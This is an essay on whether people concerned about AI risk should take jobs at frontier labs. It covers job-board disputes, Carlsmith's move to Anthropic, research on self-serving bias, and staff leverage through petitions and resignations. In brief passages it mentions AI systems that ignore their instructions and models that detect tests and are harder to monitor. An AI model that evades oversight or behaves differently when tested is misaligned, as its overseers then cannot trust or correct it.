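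Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed with Ellen about safety research. He added that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing such jobs. A colleague, Conor Barnes, then explained that the board's descriptions of the leading labs had linked to the review until someone accidentally removed the links a few weeks earlier. He restored them and took down the prompt-writing job.

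Hilton's reply is a fair defence of letting individuals decide, but it doesn't fully answer Ellen's complaint about the board. The case for a capabilities job depends on the person's alternatives, the exact work they would do and whether they will leave, and a job listing can't screen for any of these. If most applicants never read the review, its careful conditions have little effect on who applies.

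### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's listings

The argument became much more heated after the resignations at OpenAI. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) argued that the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritize real safety work. Raemon also thought the board shouldn't advertise Anthropic jobs, but considered that case less clear.

The head of the job board replied that they too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. But they said that the board existed to show people useful jobs, including ones that build career capital, and that it didn't endorse the employers. Since the news a month earlier, the only OpenAI jobs it had listed were in information security and direct safety work.

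Critics answered that a listing looks like an endorsement whatever 80,000 Hours intends. One suggested splitting the board into a short list of employers it could endorse and a longer list of jobs that might be useful. Another said the board should be able to recognise and reject fake safety jobs, and asked what would distinguish them from real ones. A third doubted that OpenAI would openly order a safety researcher to work on capabilities, but expected pressure in borderline cases and wondered how often a junior engineer could refuse before being fired.

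By dropping OpenAI's other jobs, the board had in practice moved close to Mowshowitz's position on that company, but the disagreement about presentation continued. A later commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, a post about the organisation's video channel, asked it to flag high-risk company jobs or put them in a separate category. This easy change would improve the board by warning applicants without preventing anyone from applying.

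### Why Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith explained his decision to join a lab in unusual detail, though he went to do safety work and not to train models. He thought Anthropic might be the best place for him to help, and this seemed plausible enough to make the job worth trying. He was also drawn in large part by the chance to learn. He had spent years writing about frontier AI from a distance, including a plan for solving alignment, and wanted to find out what the plan was missing. He expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

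He thought his work on the document describing Claude's character was worthwhile, though he had some sympathy with the argument that it might not matter much. On that argument, most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help. Writing "do not take over the world" is much easier than building a system that obeys. But a model might cause a disaster by following a badly written document, and in some dangerous cases it may be unclear whether a model is obeying. The wording could also affect how well training works, and could make it harder for people to use AI to seize power. He thought his background suited him to the task.

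Carlsmith then considered objections to joining any AI company. Some people think the priority should be restraining AI development, and that this is best done from outside because companies will resist it. He agreed that restraint was extremely important, but he thought the world also needed to learn how to make AI safe, and many proposed pauses are meant to allow time for that. He added that the warnings and lobbying he hoped for from Anthropic would also support restraint.

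He also worried about losing his freedom to speak. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that it would have to approve anything he published about his work there, but that he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

Because his move might make people trust Anthropic too much, he listed his disagreements with the company. He was considerably more worried about misalignment than he thought most of its leaders and staff were, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He thought its former use of secret non-disparagement agreements was bad. There was some evidence that early investors understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier, and he said that breaking such a promise would be a reason to trust its other commitments less. He accepted that its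 researchers had helped accelerate capabilities. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wished he were more confident that it would.

One reader asked Carlsmith why someone shaping Claude's character would accept shares that could lose their value if he found the model unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually, because he could donate it and because he also cared about his freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering. His candour is admirable, but his answer also shows how strongly pay can influence even someone who has thought carefully about that risk.

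One critic said the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic and that Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. Another reader replied that Carlsmith simply gave the objections less weight than the critic did. The essay's main gap is that Carlsmith chose not to explain his thinking about his alternatives, though he wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. Whether a hire does good or harm can depend on the work they give up, so readers can't fully judge his decision from what he published.

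Carlsmith still works on Claude's constitution, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*. His essay offers little support for a young engineer who plans to spend two years on pretraining, because he had a specific safety project, years of published opinions and enough standing to negotiate terms, and he started the useful work immediately.

### How short timelines weaken the plan

Skills are worth more to someone who has longer to use them. Suppose a person could do useful safety work for T years, but spends the first t of them training and doing nothing useful. If the training raises their later output by a fraction g, it pays off when

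(T − t) × (1 + g) > T

which simplifies to

g > t / (T − t)

| Years available | Gain needed from one year of training | Gain needed from two years of training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 200% |
| 5 | 25% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 25% |

Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that a year spent becoming 20% more productive would make up for the lost work in about four or five years, so training was still worthwhile for someone with five years to act. But a 20% gain takes five years to make up for a lost year, or six years including the training. Todd also thought many people could gain more than 20%, which would shorten that time, as would doing some useful work while training.

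If Leo has five years instead of ten and could start safety work now, his plan earns him 430 points even if he is certain to switch, compared with 500 for going straight into safety. If he can't get a safety job without the experience, an 11% chance of switching is enough to justify the plan. A short horizon therefore strengthens the case against delay for people who already have a safety offer, and barely changes it for people who don't.

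Todd defines the relevant horizon as the years in which a person can do the most good, which could include a period of upheaval after AI matches human abilities, and he suggests planning for at least five or ten years. He told 80,000 Hours that established people can concentrate on scenarios where AI research is automated within a few years. A new graduate may do better to prepare for the early 2030s, because ten years of experience could make someone ten or a hundred times more able to help. But his example was someone who had spent those years rising through government, so it supports building skills but doesn't show that a capabilities team is the place to build them.

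In the same interview, Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who forecast a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. Someone who starts a two-year capabilities job in December 2026 would finish in December 2028. If Clark is right, AI may by then do much of what the person went to the lab to learn. Contacts and good judgement might stay valuable for longer than engineering skill.

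An assumption behind the NeurIPS calculation is also weaker now. Before June 2023, the expert who made the calculation thought that speeding up AI at the time did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of having worried people in better positions when the critical period came. Someone who thinks that period is now close can't rely on the same assumption, because a capabilities job taken today would speed up AI during the years the plan was meant to prepare for.

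### Questions for an individual case

A person deciding whether to take a capabilities job could start with these questions:

1. **Can they get a useful safety job now?** If so, the capabilities job has to make them much better at safety work to be worth the delay. They should apply widely before assuming that the answer is no.
2. **What would they work on each day?** Making large models cheaper to train does more to speed up AI than building an application does. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles, so the answer may change during hiring.
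3. **Which skill do they need, and who else teaches it?** They can ask the safety team they hope to join what experience it wants, and whether it would count work at a less dangerous company.
4. **Would their next employer accept them?** Someone who hopes to work for a regulator or an independent evaluator should find out how it treats former lab staff who own shares.
5. **When will they leave, and who will hold them to it?** A written date is better than a general intention. For the 2023 review, 80,000 Hours suggested savings worth 6 to 12 months of expenses, and a person should also work out how much unvested stock they would lose on that date.
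6. **How many people have made the same switch?** An applicant can ask the lab how many of its capabilities staff moved to safety work in the past two years, and ask some of them how long it took.

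## Whether working at a lab changes beliefs about risk

Leo's plan to spend two years on capabilities and then move into safety only works if he still thinks AI is dangerous when the two years are up. He might join a frontier lab believing there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and two years later put the chance at 5% and see no reason to move. His estimate might have fallen because he learned something reassuring, or because he picked up the opinions of the people around him.

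### Four explanations that look alike

When lab staff seem less worried than people outside, or behave as if they were, at least four things could be happening.

| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Staff see evidence that outsiders lack, and change their minds for reasons they would have accepted before joining | Outsiders who see the same evidence move the same way, and staff get better at forecasting what AI systems will do |
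| Drift | Colleagues, loyalty or money change people's minds without good new evidence | Views move in the direction that suits the employer, and move furthest among people with the most stock or the closest ties |
| Selection | Nobody changes their mind, but people with different views join or leave | The average moves while each person's answers stay the same |
| Changed conduct | People stay as worried as before but act differently | Answers about risk stay the same while the person's work, or willingness to object, changes |

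The average belief about risk at a lab can shift because of who joins or leaves, even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, half put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and half at 5%, so the average is 12.5%. If 30 people from the more worried half resign, the average falls to about 9%.

Selection can also hide a real change. Senior staff at Anthropic could be the most worried people in the company and also the ones whose views have changed most, so Samuel Marks's remark that concern there rises with seniority doesn't rule out drift. Most of the first employees came from the AI safety community. If they arrived thinking the risk was 40% and now think it is 20%, they are still more worried than a new engineer who says 5%.

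Two people who left Anthropic describe a change in conduct more than a change in belief. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports Jacob Coxon as saying that researchers in the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in his resignation letter of how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. If they are right, a survey of beliefs alone would miss the problem.

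### How a lab job could change someone's mind

In its 2023 review of lab careers, 80,000 Hours relayed a warning from experts that people should always assume their workplace affects them psychologically. It said someone might change their mind "without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse", for example by coming to think that safety matters much less purely because their colleagues think so. 80,000 Hours considered this less of a problem because the leading labs seemed increasingly concerned about the risks. As one precaution, it suggested working part of the time with a safety-focused research group. It also thought people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not work at a lab.

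Some influence from colleagues is reasonable. If 20 able people who know the technology well all believe something, that is evidence for it. But it is weaker evidence than 20 independent opinions if those colleagues all passed the same interview, heard the same internal presentations and own the same stock.

Loyalty can affect what people notice as well as what they conclude. In a 1954 study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. For each team, its own supporters counted fewer fouls than the other team's supporters did. Similarly, a researcher who is fond of their employer might notice a rival's broken promises more readily than the employer's own.

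Stock probably distorts judgement more than salary does, because its value depends on the company's future. Psychologists call the tendency to judge evidence in one's own favour self-serving bias. This bias doesn't require dishonesty, because biased people usually believe their conclusions.

For staff at a safety-founded lab, the convenient belief is that AI is dangerous and that their company should be among those building it. A researcher might join thinking that the risk of catastrophe is 20% with the lab in the race and 22% without it. Working there could gradually raise the second estimate to 30% without changing the first. If asked how likely a catastrophe was, the researcher would still give the same answer as before joining, but would now believe that the lab reduced the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 2.

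### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments they had run with colleagues on why people fail to settle disputes even when settling would be cheaper. They concluded that people judge fairness in their own favour because they evaluate information selectively.

The best-known of these experiments used a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. In each pair of participants, both people read the same 27 pages of evidence. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both then guessed how much a judge who read the same pages had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses were, on average, almost twice as high as the drivers'.

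The bias disappeared when people read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, give the hypothesis behind this version of the experiment, which is that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate you have already made. If that carries over to AI labs, someone who studied the arguments about AI risk for years before joining may have some protection against bias on that subject, but they would have much less on questions they first think about as an employee, such as whether the company's managers are trustworthy or whether its rivals are as reckless as colleagues believe.

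Babcock and colleagues also tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. In about half the pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $22,000 without the list and under $5,000 with it. Of the pairs who wrote lists, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

In their earlier work, just telling people about the bias had made no difference. Those people expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So knowing about drift probably won't protect Leo much, but regularly writing down the best case against his employer might. Carlsmith did something similar when he published his disagreements with Anthropic before starting work there.

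These results deserve some caution because a replication found a much smaller effect. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment that varied when people learned their roles. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but one statistical analysis of the new data favoured the view that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful. The evidence for the direction of the bias is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

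Other experiments suggest that people don't need a financial stake to become biased. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case. The teacher assigned the sides effectively at random. Over 50% of those who argued for the appealing party predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who argued against it. In most classes, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect.

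Experienced professionals show a similar tendency. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their responses, five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. Auditors who imagined that the company itself had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. In further experiments with members of the public, Moore and colleagues found that people who acted for one side remained biased in their private judgements, even when they were paid more for being accurate.

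None of this shows how much a lab job changes a researcher's beliefs about risk. The experiments assigned people a side and lasted at most a few days, whereas AI researchers choose their employers and stay for months or years. The evidence about AI risk is also far more ambiguous than a file on a road accident, which should leave more room for bias. But researchers also get experimental results that can prove them wrong, and some of their colleagues will argue with them.

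### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026; dated 26 November, updated 1 December) gives an unusually direct account of this kind of bias inside a lab. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing the letter, partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

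Zarkesh thinks Anthropic justifies pushing the AI frontier largely by its distrust of the companies that might lead instead, so the more favorably its staff view those companies, the harder it is to defend their own part in speeding up AI. He wrote that people whose identities rest on altruism also find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he left.

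IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese report on the letter, adds that he had described the company's culture as a "hive mind" while he worked there. At the time, he had not realised that its distrust of other companies might be turning important potential partners into enemies. He urged his former colleagues to talk to more people elsewhere in the industry.

Zarkesh describes a bias about Anthropic's rivals and Anthropic's own effect on the world. He doesn't say working there made him think AI was less dangerous. His letter therefore fits the example of the researcher whose estimate of the risk stays at 20% while their opinion of the lab improves.

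The letter is good evidence that one thoughtful employee came to see his own reasoning as biased, but his change of mind has other possible explanations. He writes that he saw Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns, so he may have changed his mind partly because they had changed. Since leaving, he has had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and their opinions could have influenced him just as his colleagues' did. Someone who has given up a job also has a reason to believe that giving it up was right. He may also still have some bias from his old job, because Spamann cites evidence that people stay biased after they stop playing a role. But Zarkesh's doubts began while he was an employee, so the culture he describes did not prevent him from reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

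Zarkesh also says that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. If evidence alone had caused these changes, it would be surprising for all of them to suit a company that wanted to compete. But he also gives some examples that point the other way, including a recent decision to delay the company's next large pretraining run, which make the company's record harder to explain by drift alone.

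### People who stayed worried

Evan Hubinger is a prominent counterexample to the idea that lab work makes people complacent about AI. He estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The day after Coxon announced his resignation, Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

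His statement seems unlikely to have been self-serving, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Fortune (2026) described employees as "breaking ranks". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had also called the race towards self-improving AI risky, and he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies.

Still, Hubinger's estimate is weak evidence about drift in general. One figure from one date can't show whether his concern has risen or fallen since he joined. His job might even push his estimate up, because alignment research matters more if AI is likely to kill people. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. That may well be true, but it is closer to the sort of belief Zarkesh thinks the company's culture distorts.

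Coxon is in some ways a better test because he worked on capabilities. He spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently on pretraining, and was still worried enough to leave the industry. But the public hears about people like Coxon because they resign. A pretraining researcher who gradually stopped worrying would have no reason to announce it.

These cases are enough to reject the claim that working at a lab always makes people think AI is safe. They don't show what usually happens to the thousands of employees who never discuss their views in public. The available evidence makes drift more plausible in employees' opinions of their employer and its rivals than in their opinions of how dangerous AI is.

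### What Anthropic's listing does to staff incentives

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave its employees a daily price for their stake in the company. They may not think about it often, but someone with $7 million of stock can now calculate, rather than guess, that a safety decision that cuts the share price by 10% costs them $700,000.

The listing also allows employees to reduce that stake. If this person sells the full 45% that staff may sell in the first two rounds, the same fall in the share price would cost them $385,000. They would also have about $3 million in cash before tax, which would make it much easier to resign. The financial pressure on beliefs could therefore be strongest before most staff can sell and weaken afterwards, at least for those who sell.

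Departures would make any effect on beliefs harder to see. If the most worried employees sell their shares and leave, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if the money never changed anyone's mind. If most of those who leave came for the money, average worry will rise instead.

Some employees have promised to give much of their stock away. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay who appears to work at Anthropic wrote that they had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, and had not yet had a chance to sell any. Such a pledge reduces the employee's personal gain but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Someone who plans to donate $3.5 million to a cause they care about still wants the shares to rise, and can tell themselves that the reason is unselfish.

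### A study that could separate the explanations

A single survey comparing lab staff with other AI researchers could show whether they differ in how worried they are about risk, but not why. If lab staff were less worried, any of the four explanations except changed conduct could account for it. The result would also depend on the comparison group, since "industry" includes people who design advertising systems as well as those who train frontier models.

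A better study would follow the same people before, during and after their time at a lab. It would recruit candidates at the final interview stage, before they knew the result, and question both those hired and those who narrowly missed out every six months for several years. An independent organisation would have to run it and keep the answers confidential, because staff who passed an interview about their values have a reason to keep giving their employer similar answers.

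Besides estimating the probability of catastrophe, participants should estimate the risk with and without their employer, say how far they trust rival companies, and write down what evidence would make them resign. They would also forecast events that the researchers could check within a year, such as whether the lab's next model would fail a particular safety test. If staff were learning, their forecasts should become more accurate than outsiders', whereas drift would tend to produce errors in the employer's favor. To detect changed conduct, the study would need to record what each person worked on and whether they had raised objections.

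Suppose that people who join a lab lower their estimate of the risk from 20% to 12% over two years, while people who nearly joined go from 20% to 17%. Working at the lab would account for about five percentage points of the fall. To find out whether that was learning or drift, the researchers could also follow outside evaluators who see the same internal evidence but own no stock. Learning would be the likelier explanation if the evaluators' estimates also fell to about 12%, and drift would be likelier if they stayed near 17%.

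The study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five percentage points, assuming changes in individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points. Anthropic alone has added roughly 2,800 people since its confidential filing, many more than the study would need. The researchers would have to keep in touch with those who left, or selection would distort the results again.

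However, a study that started recruiting in January 2027 wouldn't have two years of answers until early 2029, and Jack Clark forecasts that AI research will probably be automated before then. The first results could come sooner if employees' beliefs start to change early. The law students became biased within an hour, so a survey of new employees after six months might already show a difference in how they view their employer.

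## Whether worried staff change what labs decide

Researchers who stay worried about AI may still have no effect on when their employer trains or releases a model. Influence over those decisions was the main benefit of the job for Ruth, the hypothetical senior researcher.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to go and the organisation loses its most active critics. The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, since managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

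Staff at a frontier lab can try to change its decisions by arguing with managers, refusing particular tasks or criticising the company in public. Arguing with managers is the least risky, but outsiders rarely hear about it, so the public record probably misses most of it. Refusing a task works only if no equally good colleague will do it instead. Public criticism reaches lawmakers, customers and job candidates, but it can get a person fired. Staff can also threaten to leave, but they can carry out that threat only once, and afterwards they have no say in the lab's next decision.

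Turning down a job offer is also a form of exit. Amodei relies on this when he asks recruits to tell rivals which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but thought candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He also thought Anthropic's standards were far too low, so he saw little benefit in pulling rivals up to them while Anthropic raced those rivals to superintelligence.

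### Why builders may have more bargaining power

Suppose a researcher asks a lab to delay a model, and the managers care only about money. They should agree if

p × L > c

Here p is how much a refusal would raise the researcher's chance of leaving, L is what the departure would cost the lab, and c is the cost of the delay. If the delay costs $50 million and losing Ruth would cost $400 million, the managers should give in if a refusal would raise her chance of leaving by more than 12.5 percentage points. Losing an ordinary safety researcher might cost $20 million, which is cheaper than the delay even if that person were certain to leave. The managers should then give in only if at least three such people would leave together.

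Real labs do seem to face this kind of pressure from staff. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that the best machine learning researchers have enormous leverage because they are so scarce that pay packages for a few have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

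When a head of alignment leaves and calls the company's models dangerous, regulators and customers may take the warning more seriously than they would from an engineer, so the departure can hurt the lab more than the loss of that person's work. But around half of OpenAI's safety staff left within a few months in 2024, and the company kept building more capable models.

The job that does most to speed up AI may therefore also give a worried person the most power to slow it down. This is a real argument for taking a capabilities job, but only for people prepared to quit. If Ruth's managers know she will never leave, p is zero and her scarcity gives her no bargaining power. Unvested stock lowers p by making it expensive to leave, while selling stock after a listing raises p. If AI agents take over more of a researcher's work, L falls, and ordinary engineers will probably lose their bargaining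 power before people like Ruth do.

Staff who want to go faster can make the same threat. If slowing down would drive other scarce researchers to a rival, the managers have to count that loss as part of c.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The largest known use of staff power at a frontier lab was a campaign to reinstate a chief executive, and it had little to do with slowing AI development. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

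The threat was unusually credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered jobs to everyone, so each employee would have lost little by leaving. OpenAI would have lost nearly its whole workforce. Staff got what they asked for, but investors also wanted Altman back. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some people presumably signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others because their colleagues had. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's most prominent safety advocates, signed the letter after having voted to dismiss Altman.

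The board hadn't publicly given a safety reason for firing Sam Altman, so the staff who signed the letter weren't opposing a particular precaution. But the directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors, and the staff's threat to quit left them unable to enforce their decision. Giving employees more power makes a lab more careful only if most of them, or the ones it most needs to keep, want it to be.

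Even at a safety-founded lab, staff may not be more cautious than leadership. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If the report is right, some staff were less cautious on this question than he was.

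### Anthropic's dropped commitments

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The promise was its version of the thresholds that Paul Christiano had discussed with one of its founders. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

That June, Anthropic argued that one company could pause more easily than several but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It favoured a pause only if several well-resourced labs in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms, Fortune (2026) reported. The same week, OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

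Anthropic's many safety-motivated employees didn't prevent the change, and some may have welcomed it. A researcher who is terrified of AI can still believe that if one company paused alone, only the least careful companies would benefit. Mrinank Sharma, the safeguards researcher, resigned the same month, but his remarks about how hard it is to act on one's values were too general to show that he left over this decision.

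Dropping a written commitment also weakens employees' influence. An employee who thinks a training run is too dangerous can no longer point out that the company would be breaking its own promise, and each time has to persuade managers that a pause is worthwhile.

### The "pacing the frontier" petition

In late July 2026, staff from several companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signers at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signers argued that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to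 develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement's signers did not ask their own employers to slow down, but some wanted more than it requested. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

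Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI signed the petition, so it would be misleading to describe it as staff putting pressure on management. The signatories included Amodei, at least four of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch, reports that both companies endorsed the petition from their official accounts. OpenAI said in its endorsement that the world might at some point have to control how fast AI advanced, and that it hoped to work with other labs on ways to do so. Neither endorsement committed the company to delay anything.

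The petition did reveal a disagreement at Meta, where chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed it and Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day. Zuckerberg argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous. Other critics suspected that leading companies wanted to use regulation to change the rules of competition.

A thousand signatures is also a small share of the workforce. If every signer were a researcher or engineer, they would make up about 6% of the 20,900 that Zeki Data counted at ten companies, though the signers' companies may not match those ten exactly. Over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter and threatened to leave. The 2026 petition included no threat, so executives could support it without giving anything up.

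### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the pretraining researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic continues because its people understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon thought that a private company should not make this decision, and that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

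Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, and he told Axios that he hadn't personally seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). He was afraid that pressure to move fast would lead teams to skip steps in overseeing their models, which had become harder to monitor and now routinely detected tests. He also thought the industry could be too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people could use this fear to justify pushing ahead. Stanciuc points out that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

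Anthropic stock doesn't vest until an employee has worked there for six months. Coxon left after about four, so he gave up stock in a company that was about to go public, which makes it hard to argue that he acted for money. He still held OpenAI stock, but he criticised OpenAI just as strongly. His short time at Anthropic limits how much he could have seen there, and paddo cites a report that he arrived only in July, which would make it even shorter.

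Coxon's announcement had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Planning explains some of the difference, since The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, but paddo attributes most of it to the colleagues who agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk was above 10%, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". At OpenAI, Pachocki called for extreme caution, and two safety employees wrote in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down.

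Here builders and safety staff strengthened each other's position. People could easily have dismissed a junior pretraining researcher as ignorant of the evidence, but Hubinger, who was in charge of alignment science at the same company, said the researcher was right. Hubinger, in turn, probably had more people listening to him than ever before.

The chief executives responded within a week. On 11 September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. He then publicly backed slower development and said the drawbacks would be worth accepting to keep people confident in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree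 with him."

Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but did not accept his remedy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes a proposal that "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Evaluators with employee-level access make it harder for a company to hide a broken promise, so paddo was too harsh in concluding that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". But the evaluators can't stop a training run, and Amodei offered nothing close to a ban.

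Anthropic had also begun to change its public position before Coxon left. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that the company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon probably had more influence on when Amodei spoke and how many people were listening than on what Amodei thought.

### OpenAI's shift on politics

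Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised a pro-AI political group that Greg Brockman, the company's president, was funding. By the end of September, Brockman had dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million, according to Curi. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation and the candidates who supported it to working with state lawmakers.

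Of the changes in 2026, the one to the donation most closely matches a public objection from staff, though OpenAI lost little by giving it up. Supporting the bills could burden OpenAI more, since new laws will apply to it for years, but the link to staff pressure is weaker. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology "ultimately drives our policy positions". Employees have reason to overstate their influence, and a company negotiating with governments doesn't want to look as though its researchers control its policy.

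Some people in Washington disliked the researchers' influence. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Curi writes that researchers also made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If officials stop believing that executives can speak for their companies, staff may gain a veto over agreements with the government, including agreements that would make AI safer.

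### How much dissent OpenAI allowed

On 1 October, the day after news of the dropped donation, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi presents the firings as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent.

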